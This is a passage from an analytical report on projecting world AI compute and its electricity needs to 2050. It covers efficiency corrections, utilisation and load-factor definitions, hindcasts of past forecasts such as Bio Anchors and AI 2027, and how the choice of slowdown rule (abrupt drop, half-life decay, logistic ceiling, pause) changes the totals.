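Halving the B100's speed and applying the 2.5 multiplier for the whole facility gives 10¹² FLOP/J. The table shows how much power the published totals need with and without these corrections.

| Scenario in 2050 | Efficiency gain | Chips alone, sparse rating (TW) | Whole facility, dense rating (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 6.5 | 33 |
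| Moderate | 16-fold | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Highly Optimistic | none | 622 | 3,110 |
| Highly Optimistic | 16-fold | 39 | 194 |
| Highly Optimistic | 200-fold | 3.1 | 16 |
| Highly Optimistic | 512-fold | 1.2 | 6.1 |

The earlier estimates of 7 and 18 TW for the Highly Optimistic scenario were based on the rebuilt total and the average efficiency of chips now in service, so they differ slightly from the figures in the last column.

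The Moderate scenario is possible only with large efficiency gains. Its rebuilt total is about half the published one, so after a 16-fold efficiency gain it would need about 1 TW of capacity. At a load factor of 70%, its data centres would use 6,400 TWh a year, or 13% of the 50,000 TWh projected for 2050. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $510 billion a year. That is affordable, but the electricity use is well above the 4,300 TWh that Fan and colleagues give as the upper bound for all data centres in the middle pathway.

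Efficiency would have to improve about 3,800-fold for the published Highly Optimistic total to use no more than a tenth of projected electricity at the same load factor. The estimates of CMOS limits imply a less than 5% chance that CMOS chips could improve that much, so the scenario needs either a new kind of chip or a far larger power supply.

The corrected efficiency also weakens Shiller's argument that, even without much more efficient processors, power is unlikely to be a major limit below 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP/J, 10²³ FLOP/s takes 100 GW, or 3% of the world's present electricity consumption, which seems achievable. But 10²⁴ FLOP/s takes 1 TW, or about 30%. Shiller estimates that 1% of the world's electricity could support about 10²³ FLOP/s, but with the correction it supports 3.4 × 10²², little more than the peak capacity of AI data centres in early 2026.

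### Extending the 2031 forecast to 2050

Europe 2031 projects 370 GW of AI data centres in 2031, with growth slowing to 1.25-fold a year. The forecast ends there, but a modeller who needs a figure for 2050 might keep the final growth rate:

370 GW × 1.25¹⁹ ≈ 26,000 GW = 26 TW

At a load factor of 70%, these data centres would draw 18 TW on average, more than five times the world's present electricity use. The next table compares this path with projected supply, assuming supply rises in a straight line from the IEA's 33,600 TWh in 2030 to 50,000 TWh in 2050.

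| Year | AI data centre capacity (TW) | Average draw (TW) | Share of projected electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 2035 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 15% |
| 2040 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 40% |
| 2045 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 112% |
| 2050 | 26 | 18 | 315% |

The path becomes implausible well before AI would need all the world's electricity. In 2035, data centres would add 181 GW and use about 1,100 TWh more than the year before. That equals the entire annual growth in world electricity use that the IEA expects in the late 2020s, leaving none for new factories, cars or air conditioners.

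Growth of 1.25-fold a year doubles capacity every 3.1 years, or six times between 2031 and 2050, though it is slower than the 2.2-fold growth at the start of the forecast. A modeller can avoid underestimating its effect by choosing a share of electricity for 2050 and working backwards to the growth rate. The next table does this from 370 GW in 2031, again with 50,000 TWh in 2050 and a load factor of 70%.

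| AI's share of electricity in 2050 | Capacity in 2050 (TW) | Growth a year from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 4.2% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 8.1% |
| 50% | 4.1 | 13.5% |
| 100% | 8.2 | 17.7% |

If the forecast of 370 GW for 2031 is right, power for AI can hardly grow faster than 8% a year after that, so most further growth in compute would have to come from efficiency gains. The logistic curve fitted to the same forecast levels off near 0.52 TW, which is about 6% of projected electricity in 2050 and a fiftieth of the 26 TW. Both paths match the forecast up to 2031.

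### Three measures of use

A power ceiling limits how many chips can run, but the work they do also depends on how fully operators use them. Forecasters often call several different ratios "utilisation":

- Working time is the share of time that chips are running a job.
- Speed reached is the share of rated speed that they achieve while running it.
- Electrical load factor is average power draw as a share of capacity.

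Monitoring software can show a chip as 100% busy when it is running at 40% of its rated speed, so readers can easily mistake the share of time a chip is working for the speed at which it works.

Few companies publish measurements from large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest model trained on up to 16,384 H100s and reached 38–43% of their rated 16-bit speed. During a 54-day period, 466 interruptions stopped the job, but the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Multiplying 38–43% by 90% gives 34–39% of peak, which supports the 35% assumed so far.

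Inference, which means running a trained model for users, often achieves less because chips wait for data from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token. If the chip serves one user, it performs about 3.35 × 10¹² operations a second, or 0.3% of its dense 16-bit speed. If it serves 64 users together, it reads each parameter once and uses it 64 times, reaching about 21%. Larger groups raise the percentage further, but each user waits longer for an answer.

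*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope and colleagues at Google, 2022) reports the same pattern for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The chips reached 43–76% of their rated speed while reading prompts, when they can process many tokens at once, but only 14–33% while generating text. The low end of each range came from settings that gave users faster answers. Operators have since improved their software, but reasoning models generate far more text per question.

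Chips used for inference are probably also busy for less of the time than chips used for training. A training job runs day and night, while a company serving users needs enough chips for the busiest hour and may leave some idle at other times. Developers can use the idle chips for less urgent work.

Load factors are easier to estimate for data centres in general than for those built for AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports a Gartner forecast that the world's data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026 and have a capacity of 132 GW. Running 132 GW for a full year would take 1,156 TWh, so the load factor is 49%. If 132 GW is the capacity at the end of the year and the previous year's 104 GW is the capacity at the start, the average is 118 GW and the load factor is 55%.

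*Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* describes another forecast, in which the utilisation rate of all data centres rises from 59% to 69% as AI takes a larger share of the work. This rate is probably a load factor, since the forecast concerns energy. The rise suggests that AI sites run closer to capacity than others, so the 70% used here for AI may be reasonable, but it is not a measurement.

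The load factor also depends on which capacity is used to calculate it. According to the IEA, operators fill new sites with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Dividing consumption by the size of the connection therefore gives a lower load factor than dividing it by the capacity of the installed equipment. An average also doesn't show rapid changes, and the load of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second.

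### Which ratios to multiply

To get from the chips sold to the operations they perform, a modeller multiplies

delivered compute = rated speed of chips sold × share installed × working time × speed reached.

Utilisation is the share of time that chips are working multiplied by the share of their rated speed that they reach. The training figures give 90% × 40% = 36%. If inference chips worked 70% of the time at 20% of their rated speed, both illustrative values, their utilisation would be 14%. EPRI notes that OpenAI and Google have reported giving similar amounts of power to training and inference. With an even split, average utilisation would be 25%, and the peak of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s in early 2026 would deliver 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10²². A continued shift towards inference could lower the average further.

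The load factor does not belong in this product, because utilisation already accounts for idle time. It belongs only in calculations that involve electricity consumed:

| Starting figure | Multiply by | Common double count |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | rated speed, share installed, utilisation | load factor |
| Capacity of working data centres (W) | peak FLOP/J, utilisation | load factor, share installed |
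| Average power consumed (W) | peak FLOP/J, utilisation ÷ load factor | utilisation without dividing by load factor |

The double count in the last row can be large. If the 30 GW of AI data centres consume 21 GW on average, multiplying 21 GW by 10¹² FLOP/J and 35% utilisation gives 0.74 × 10²² FLOP/s instead of 1.05 × 10²².

Some published utilisation figures cover an entire training run, including interruptions. Multiplying such a figure by working time would count the interruptions twice.

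### How much utilisation can change a total

Raising utilisation from 20% to 80% would multiply delivered compute by four, whereas Shiller's highest and lowest scenarios for 2050 differ by a factor of 30,000. Even that fourfold gain would require 80% utilisation, which neither Meta's training run nor Google's text generation came near.

A fourfold gain is worth a different number of years depending on how fast peak compute is growing:

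| Growth in peak compute a year | Years of growth equal to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 |
| 1.4-fold | 4.1 |
| 1.1-fold | 14.5 |

Better utilisation therefore matters little during a boom but becomes important after growth has slowed. Shiller expects that if hardware stops improving, operators will use their chips better by matching them more closely to their workloads, and suggests that people may be less careful with compute when it is plentiful. If both are right, utilisation will be higher in scenarios with less compute, so delivered totals will differ less between scenarios than peak totals.

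Like power, utilisation can exceed its upper limit in a careless projection. If utilisation rises from 20% to 40% in five years, it grows by 15% a year. A modeller who included that growth in a general growth rate and extended it for 24 years would unknowingly assume that chips ran at more than 550% of their rated speed.

### Idle stocks

The factor of four applies to chips that operators are trying to keep busy. Shiller thinks most of the world's compute may go unused, for example in military drones stored in warehouses or in phones whose owners need the AI chip only every five or ten minutes. A chip that works for ten seconds every ten minutes runs 1.7% of the time. If such devices held 80% of the world's peak compute, and data centres with 25% utilisation held the rest, the whole stock would deliver about 5% of its peak.

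Idle chips also affect how quickly AI use could expand. If data centres had enough spare chips and power to raise utilisation from 20% to 80% within a few months, delivered compute would grow as much as it now does in a year and a half, without any new production. Scenarios that report only delivered compute leave out this reserve, while those that report only peak compute count it as already in use.

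A shortage of electricity could also leave chips idle. The published Moderate total needs 2.0 TW of data centres after a 16-fold efficiency gain, but a tenth of the electricity projected for 2050 could keep only 0.82 TW running at a 70% load factor. About 60% of the chips would have to stay off. At 35% utilisation, the rest would deliver 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or 14% of the whole stock's peak. If chips were still improving, operators would lose less compute because they would switch off the oldest and least efficient ones first.

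## How past projections turned out

Nobody can yet check a projection for 2050, but many older forecasts of computing have reached or neared their target dates. The best-known forecasts of computing's electricity use from before 2020 were far too high, while forecasts of AI since then have mostly been too low.

### Electricity forecasts before the AI boom

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use nearly half of America's electricity within a decade. By the mid-2000s the share was a few per cent, according to Özgün and colleagues. Huber and Mills had assumed that the rapid growth of the dot-com years would continue. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated at the time that Huber and Mills had also overstated the internet's existing electricity use about eightfold.

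In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei forecast how much electricity communication technology would use in 2030, based on expected growth in data traffic and assumptions about the electricity needed to handle it. In their worst case, where efficiency improves slowly, communication technology uses 51% of the world's electricity and data centres alone use about 8,000 TWh. The IEA now expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, so the worst-case figure for data centres looks more than eight times too high.

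Masanet and colleagues (2020) explained why such forecasts had failed by estimating the stock of servers, storage and network equipment and how much electricity each type used. From 2010 to 2018, data centres' electricity use rose by about 6% while their computing output rose 6.5-fold. Output grew about 26% a year and efficiency about 25%. Growth in electricity use is the small difference between these two rates, so a modest error in either one greatly changes the forecast. A forecaster who predicted output perfectly but assumed efficiency gains of 15% a year would have expected electricity use to double over the eight years.

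Özgün and colleagues partly blame "bottom-up" methods for the old errors, but Masanet and colleagues also used a bottom-up method. The forecasters who went wrong had extrapolated demand without allowing for improvements such as virtualisation, which lets one server do the work of several. Similarly, some extrapolations in 2017 projected that Bitcoin mining would consume all the world's electricity, but its share has stayed below 0.5%.

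Another prediction from 2015, that data centres would triple their electricity use within a decade, was too high but closer than a forecast of no growth would have been. Their use rose 2.4-fold, from roughly 200 TWh in 2015 to 485 TWh in 2025. Özgün and colleagues count the prediction as an exaggeration, and in 2020 it did look far too high.

Koomey and Masanet have since warned against projecting the electricity use of information technology more than a few years ahead, because equipment and habits change too quickly. Modellers can get an idea of how large the errors can be by hindcasting, which means fitting a method only to the data available at some past date and comparing its projection with what happened next. The table shows hindcasts for the simplest method, which extends the latest growth rate. It uses the growth that Özgün and colleagues report for 2000 to 2010, Masanet and colleagues'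 figures for 2010 to 2018, and the IEA's figure for 2025.

| Base period | Growth a year | Years projected | Projected increase | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 14.9% | 2005–2018 | 6.1-fold | 1.65-fold |
| 2005–2010 | 9.3% | 2010–2018 | 2.0-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 2010–2018 | 0.7% | 2018–2025 | 1.05-fold | 2.4-fold |

The first two projections are 3.7 and 1.9 times too high, and the third is less than half the true figure. The last row combines two sources that may count data centres differently, but the IEA's figures alone show a 1.8-fold rise from 2020 to 2025. A modeller who responded to the failed forecasts of the 2000s by extrapolating from the flat years would have missed the AI boom. Fan and colleagues use one calibration period from before the boom and one from after it began.

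### Forecasts of AI compute and spending

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI as capable as a person. Its framework, Bio Anchors, projected spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency separately, and Davidson later revised it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a review by John Crox to compare Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. In the table, the expected figure for physical compute is 3.6 divided by the expected growth in algorithmic efficiency.

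| Input | Expected growth a year | Actual growth a year | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | about 4-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | about 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | about 230-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and price-performance. They underestimated physical compute, probably mostly because they left out the length of training runs. Developers have been lengthening their runs, but they cannot continue at this pace for decades.

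The error in algorithmic efficiency was much larger. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate, expecting slower progress on a harder and broader task. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress was faster, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image classifiers. Cotra had said that this was the least researched of the model's four inputs. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

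Cotra's largest error, in algorithmic efficiency, would not affect a scenario that counts only FLOP/s, but the error in physical compute would. The actual annual growth factor was 1.3 times the expected one, and the same error sustained for 24 years would make the projected total more than 500 times too low.

Cotra also assumed that growth in spending on the largest training run would slow after a rapid rise to 2025, to 1.32-fold a year, until spending reached 1% of GDP. Price-performance would improve at the same rate. By Epoch AI's estimate, price-performance has grown somewhat faster, at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Spending has grown much faster, with the cost of a leading training system rising 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026 in Nesov's figures. SemiAnalysis now expects world spending on AI chips to grow only 10% a year from 2028 to 2030. If that is right, the slowdown in spending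 will come a few years later than Cotra assumed and be sharper.

AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than most people forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which describes very rapid progress, projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

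Higher revenue pays for more chips, so these errors matter for compute. But a company that has beaten old forecasts may still be slowing down, which was part of SemiAnalysis's reason for its November cut. Todd predicted $225 billion for the end of 2026 but thinks this may be too high.

Some forecasters base the length of the boom on historical precedents instead of fitting a curve. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has growth lasting two years, like the dot-com boom; five years, like the spread of personal computers; or at least eight, like the Second Industrial Revolution. In its most aggressive scenario, cumulative capital spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. SemiAnalysis's forecast is higher even after a recent cut, with buyers spending about $2.5 trillion on chips alone between 2028 and 2030.

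BloombergNEF has revised its figures almost as quickly. It now projects 118 GW for American data centres in 2030, more than the 106 GW it had earlier projected for 2035, although one figure measures capacity and the other demand.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast so far

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast is unusually easy to check because Dean gave figures for every year. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's count of chips sold by the end of 2025 and the power those chips need. The estimates for the end of 2026 assume compute sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and power grows 1.9-fold.

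| End of year | Stock, forecast (million H100e) | Stock, estimated (million H100e) | Power, forecast (GW) | Power, estimated (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 54 | 29 | about 57 |
| 2027 | 100 | – | 62 | – |

If the stock keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold 100 million H100e by around August 2027, four months ahead of the forecast. Installation takes one or two quarters, so data centres would have that many in operation between November 2027 and early 2028. The forecast was made almost three years ahead and looks accurate so far, though its last year is still to come.

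Dean's power figures are about half of Epoch AI's estimates. Dean forecast 29 GW for the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's similar figure of 30 GW is for the beginning of that year. Dean allowed 750 watts for each H100e at the end of 2025, whereas dividing Epoch AI's 30 GW by 20 million H100e gives 1,500 watts. For an H100 itself, Dean allowed 1,000 watts including the data centre's overheads, compared with 1,750 using Epoch AI's multiplier. The error comes from converting chips to electricity, so it would have been just as large if Dean had predicted chip sales perfectly.

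The AI Futures Project also projected 435 GW of AI data centres by 2030 and later lowered this to 300 GW. Starting from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, power would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to reach 435 GW by the end of 2030, or 1.95-fold to reach it by the start of that year. The corresponding rates for 300 GW are 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold. Power is now growing about 1.9-fold a year, so data to late 2026 do not rule out either figure. The project probably lowered its projection more because it expects growth to slow than because growth has fallen short so far.

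Other forecasts for 2030 are much lower. Tomales Bay Capital quotes a projection by the property company JLL that data centres of all kinds will grow from 103 to 200 GW. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports that EPRI and Epoch AI put American AI capacity at around 5 GW in 2025 and thought it could exceed 50 GW by 2030. That is tenfold growth, the same as from 30 to 300 GW, so most of this gap comes from the starting value. Dean places five-sixths of AI data-centre power in the United States. At that share, 50 GW there would mean about 60 GW worldwide, which could be reached early in 2027.

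In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It put overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace but found compute growth mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest training run. Laboratories had roughly the chips forecast but used them for other things. Dean had forecast that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would finish in February 2026, but the project's best guess was that nobody had yet trained a model with more compute than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has an estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of Dean's figure.

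### Estimates of training compute

Such comparisons rely partly on guesswork, because most laboratories keep their training compute secret. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*.

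In the same discussion, Nesov explained how one of these estimates had gone wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the chip estimate to 25,000. The original guess depended on assumptions about the model's size, its number format, how fully chips are used when serving it, and how much text Anthropic trained it on per parameter. Nesov now thinks that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and half as much text per parameter, and that utilisation is lower. Outsiders cannot observe any of these, so several combinations fit the same evidence.

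The disclosure also bears on a forecast that Epoch AI made for regulators, who often use training compute to decide which models to cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The count will rise more slowly if Anthropic's efficiency is typical, but it may not be. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms.

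The disclosure hardly changes world totals, since Epoch AI counts chips from sales and not from training runs. It does matter to modellers who estimate totals from the largest training run, or who assume that AI progress required a certain amount of hardware. If Anthropic used less compute than outsiders believed, better algorithms account for more of the progress, and forecasters such as Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by even more.

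### Hindcasting and the choice of base period

Calibration works well for starting values. A comparison with sales and power data would have revealed the eightfold error of Huber and Mills and the twofold error in Dean's power figures. Calibration works less well for growth rates, because the modeller has to choose which years to use.

Projections of AI chip sales depend heavily on which growth rate is extended. Buyers acquired 1.3 million H100e in 2023. Extending that year's roughly sixfold growth would have given a projection of 47 million for 2025, 3.4 times the actual 13.7 million. The longer record of Nvidia chips since 2019 gives growth of 2.3-fold a year and a projection of 6.9 million, about half the actual figure. An intermediate rate of 3.7-fold a year would have given 18 million, 31% too high.

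However, forecasting a midpoint between two trends is not always reliable. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend in AI capabilities since 2024 would continue or revert to the older one, and Todd often forecast a point about halfway between them. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

Hindcasting can help a modeller choose between curves by testing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. This is a better test than closeness of fit, because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this test to compare several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. However, hindcasting can detect a new trend only after the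 trend has begun.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the most recent change in trend, using figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A straight line fitted at the end of 2025 would have matched four years of data but missed the acceleration that began two months later. The new rate is uncertain because there are so few models.

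A one-year forecast can be close even when its growth rate is wrong, because the error has little time to compound. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. But even over one year, respondents in a survey cited by the AI Futures Project underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two.

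Even if the trend never changed, five years of data would determine a growth rate too loosely for a projection of 25 years. Suppose compute grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and each of five annual measurements has a typical error of 0.1 orders, or about 25%. A straight line through the logarithms would explain about 98% of the variation, which looks excellent. The standard error of its slope is

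0.1 ÷ √[(−2)² + (−1)² + 0² + 1² + 2²] = 0.1 ÷ √10 = 0.032 orders a year.

Over 25 years this becomes 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six. With only five data points, the 95% interval is about three times as wide on the logarithmic scale, so the projection could be 300 times too high or too low.

A change in trend can produce a far larger error, and five years of data may not show it. A logistic curve that starts out growing 2.5-fold a year and has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below an exponential curve with the same initial growth. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's multiplier for data-centre power is about 20%, so present data could not distinguish the two curves. Yet the logistic curve can rise only another 20-fold, while the exponential would rise about nine billion-fold in 25 years. Evidence for a ceiling has to come from outside the growth record, such as from electricity supply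 or the physics of chips.

One response is to fit a model in more than one way and combine the results. The AI Futures Project does this to forecast when AI will automate coding. It anchors its model once to revenue and once to how much AI speeds up research, then takes a weighted mixture of the results (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). A compute modeller could do the same with several base periods, but would still have to use judgement to choose the weights.

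A longer base period also helps, because it includes both booms and lulls. Multiplying the increases for 2000–2005, 2005–2010, 2010–2018 and 2018–2025 gives

2.0 × 1.56 × 1.06 × 2.37 = 7.8,

so data centres' electricity use grew about 8.6% a year over the whole 25 years. Someone who had assumed that rate in 2000 would have been wrong in most of the years between and right in 2025. Another 7.8-fold rise from 485 TWh would lead to about 3,800 TWh in 2050, inside Fan and colleagues' bounds and close to the 3,700 TWh in BloombergNEF's earlier edition. This is still only one 25-year period, and its early years rest on rougher estimates. For AI chips there is no comparable record, since Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 and cover a single boom.

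## How the timing and shape of a slowdown change the total

Modellers cannot determine from past data when growth in AI compute will slow, so every total for 2050 depends on an assumed slowdown rule. Running one baseline under several rules shows how much that assumption matters. The baseline here starts at a peak of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s in early 2026 and grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world would have 1.1 × 10³² FLOP/s in early 2050, about 3.6 billion times as much as in 2026.

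### An abrupt drop

The simplest rule keeps growth at 2.5-fold a year for T years and then drops it at once to a lower rate. With a lower rate of 1.4-fold a year, the figure that *Slowdown After 2028* uses for a world in which spending has levelled off,

peak compute in 2050 = 3 × 10²² × 2.5^T × 1.4^(24 − T)

If the drop comes at the start of 2030, compute grows 39-fold in the four fast years and 837-fold in the twenty slower ones. The total is 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s. Postponing the drop by a year replaces a year of 1.4-fold growth with a year of 2.5-fold growth, which multiplies the total by about 1.8. Postponing it by five years multiplies the total by 18, and postponing it by ten years multiplies it by 330.

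The result also depends on whether the rule applies to the stock or to production. If production growth drops to 1.4-fold, the stock keeps growing faster than that for several years, because each year's output is still large relative to the existing stock. The 2050 total would be 2.1 times as high as under the formula above if no chips were retired, and about 1.7 times as high if chips lasted five years.

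A slowdown delays higher levels of compute more than lower ones. If the growth rate drops in 2030, the world reaches 10²⁵ FLOP/s four years later than it otherwise would, 10²⁶ about eight years later and 10²⁷ almost thirteen years later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also finds longer delays for more demanding milestones in AI capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, holds compute growth at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and assumes that task length grows in proportion to compute growth.

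### Gradual decay

Growth could also fade slowly. A modeller can let the logarithm of the growth factor halve every h years:

growth factor after t years = 2.5^(2^(−t/h))

With a half-life of five years, growth falls from 2.5-fold a year in 2026 to 1.58-fold in 2031 and 1.26-fold in 2036. Adding up the logarithms over 24 years gives

total growth = 2.5^[(h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−24/h))]

The exponent is the number of years at full speed that would produce the same growth. With a half-life of three years, the exponent is 4.3 and compute grows about 52-fold. With a half-life of five years, it is 7.0 and compute grows about 590-fold, and with ten years, it is 11.7 and compute grows about 45,000-fold.

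These three paths are hard to tell apart at first. In the first year, the stock grows 2.27-fold with the three-year half-life and 2.42-fold with the ten-year one, a difference of 7%. By 2050 the two stocks differ almost 900-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024 but no statistically significant trend, which is compatible with all three half-lives.

Hemmati and colleagues use a stepped version of this rule for Europe, though they do not describe it that way. In their base pathway, the growth rate halves in 2035 and again in 2040.

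The half-life rule puts a ceiling on total growth. However long growth continued, compute would increase no more than 53-fold with a three-year half-life, 740-fold with five years and 550,000-fold with ten. The path is a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its starting point. Choosing a half-life therefore also sets a maximum, which the modeller may not have checked for plausibility.

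### A ceiling that early data cannot fix

Other modellers set a ceiling directly, usually with a logistic curve. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached:

growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

y(t) = L ÷ [1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)]

Here y is the stock, y₀ is its starting value, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate, which is ln 2.5, or 0.916, in the baseline. The table shows the curve's values for three ceilings.

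| Ceiling (FLOP/s) | Stock in early 2029 (FLOP/s) | Half the ceiling reached | Stock in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²³ | 2032 | 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²³ | 2037 | 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10²³ | 2042 | 10²⁹ |

After three more years, the projection with the lowest ceiling would differ from the other two by only 4%, well within the error of any chip count, and those with ceilings of 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ would still look identical.

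The fit is unstable because small differences in measured growth greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose unconstrained growth is known to be exactly 2.5-fold a year. If the latest data show 2.3-fold growth, the ceiling is 11 times the present stock. At 2.4-fold it is 22 times, at 2.45-fold it is 45 times, and at 2.5-fold there is no ceiling. Epoch AI's earlier fit to chip sales had a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, many times wider than these differences.

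Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data show a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. The problem is worse if the true curve is not logistic. In one of their examples, growth is purely exponential until the stock reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from before the halfway point would be consistent with every ceiling more than twice the latest value. For a true logistic curve, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop before the curve's late stage.

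Forecasters have often predicted the turning point of a growth curve too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it has kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a July 2020 paper that expected 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, but the eventual number was at least ten times as high. Curve-fitting software makes this error more likely. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting programs flatten a logistic curve as early and as low as their settings allow. The survey recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling, which offsets the bias but adds no information about where the ceiling is.

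If a modeller instead sets the ceiling from a physical or economic limit, the logistic curve is needed only to show how compute approaches that ceiling, and the path may hardly matter by 2050.

### A temporary pause

A war, a financial crash or a deliberate halt could pause growth for a few years. If the stock stays level for d years and growth then resumes at g-fold a year until 2050, the pause reduces the total by a factor of g^d. A two-year pause therefore reduces it by a factor of 6.25 at 2.5-fold growth and 1.96 at 1.4-fold growth.

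When the baseline already includes a later slowdown, the modeller has to decide whether a pause also postpones that slowdown. For example, a pause from 2028 to 2030 could be added to the scenario where growth drops to 1.4-fold in 2030. If the drop still comes in 2030, perhaps because factories reach a limit that year, the pause replaces two fast years and the total falls 6.25-fold, to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s. If the pause postpones the drop to 2032, the two fast years still happen and two slow years at the end are lost instead. The total is then 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, half the original figure.

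A pause can reduce compute in 2050 by even less on a logistic path. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, compute would still be at the ceiling in 2050. If chipmakers kept producing at a constant rate during a two-year pause, the stock would grow 2.2-fold from the baseline. Once production growth resumed, however, the stock would end up smaller than without the pause by almost the full factor of 6.25.

### Slowdown rules compared with other errors

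| Rule | Growth, 2026–2050 | Peak compute in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Growth a year in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 billion-fold | 1.1 × 10³² | 2.5-fold |
| Drop to 1.4 in 2028 | 10,000-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4-fold |
| Drop to 1.4 in 2030 | 33,000-fold | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4-fold |
| The same, with a pause in 2028–2030 | 5,200-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4-fold |
| Drop to 1.4 in 2035 | 590,000-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.4-fold |
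| Half-life of 3 years | 52-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.004-fold |
| Half-life of 5 years | 590-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.03-fold |
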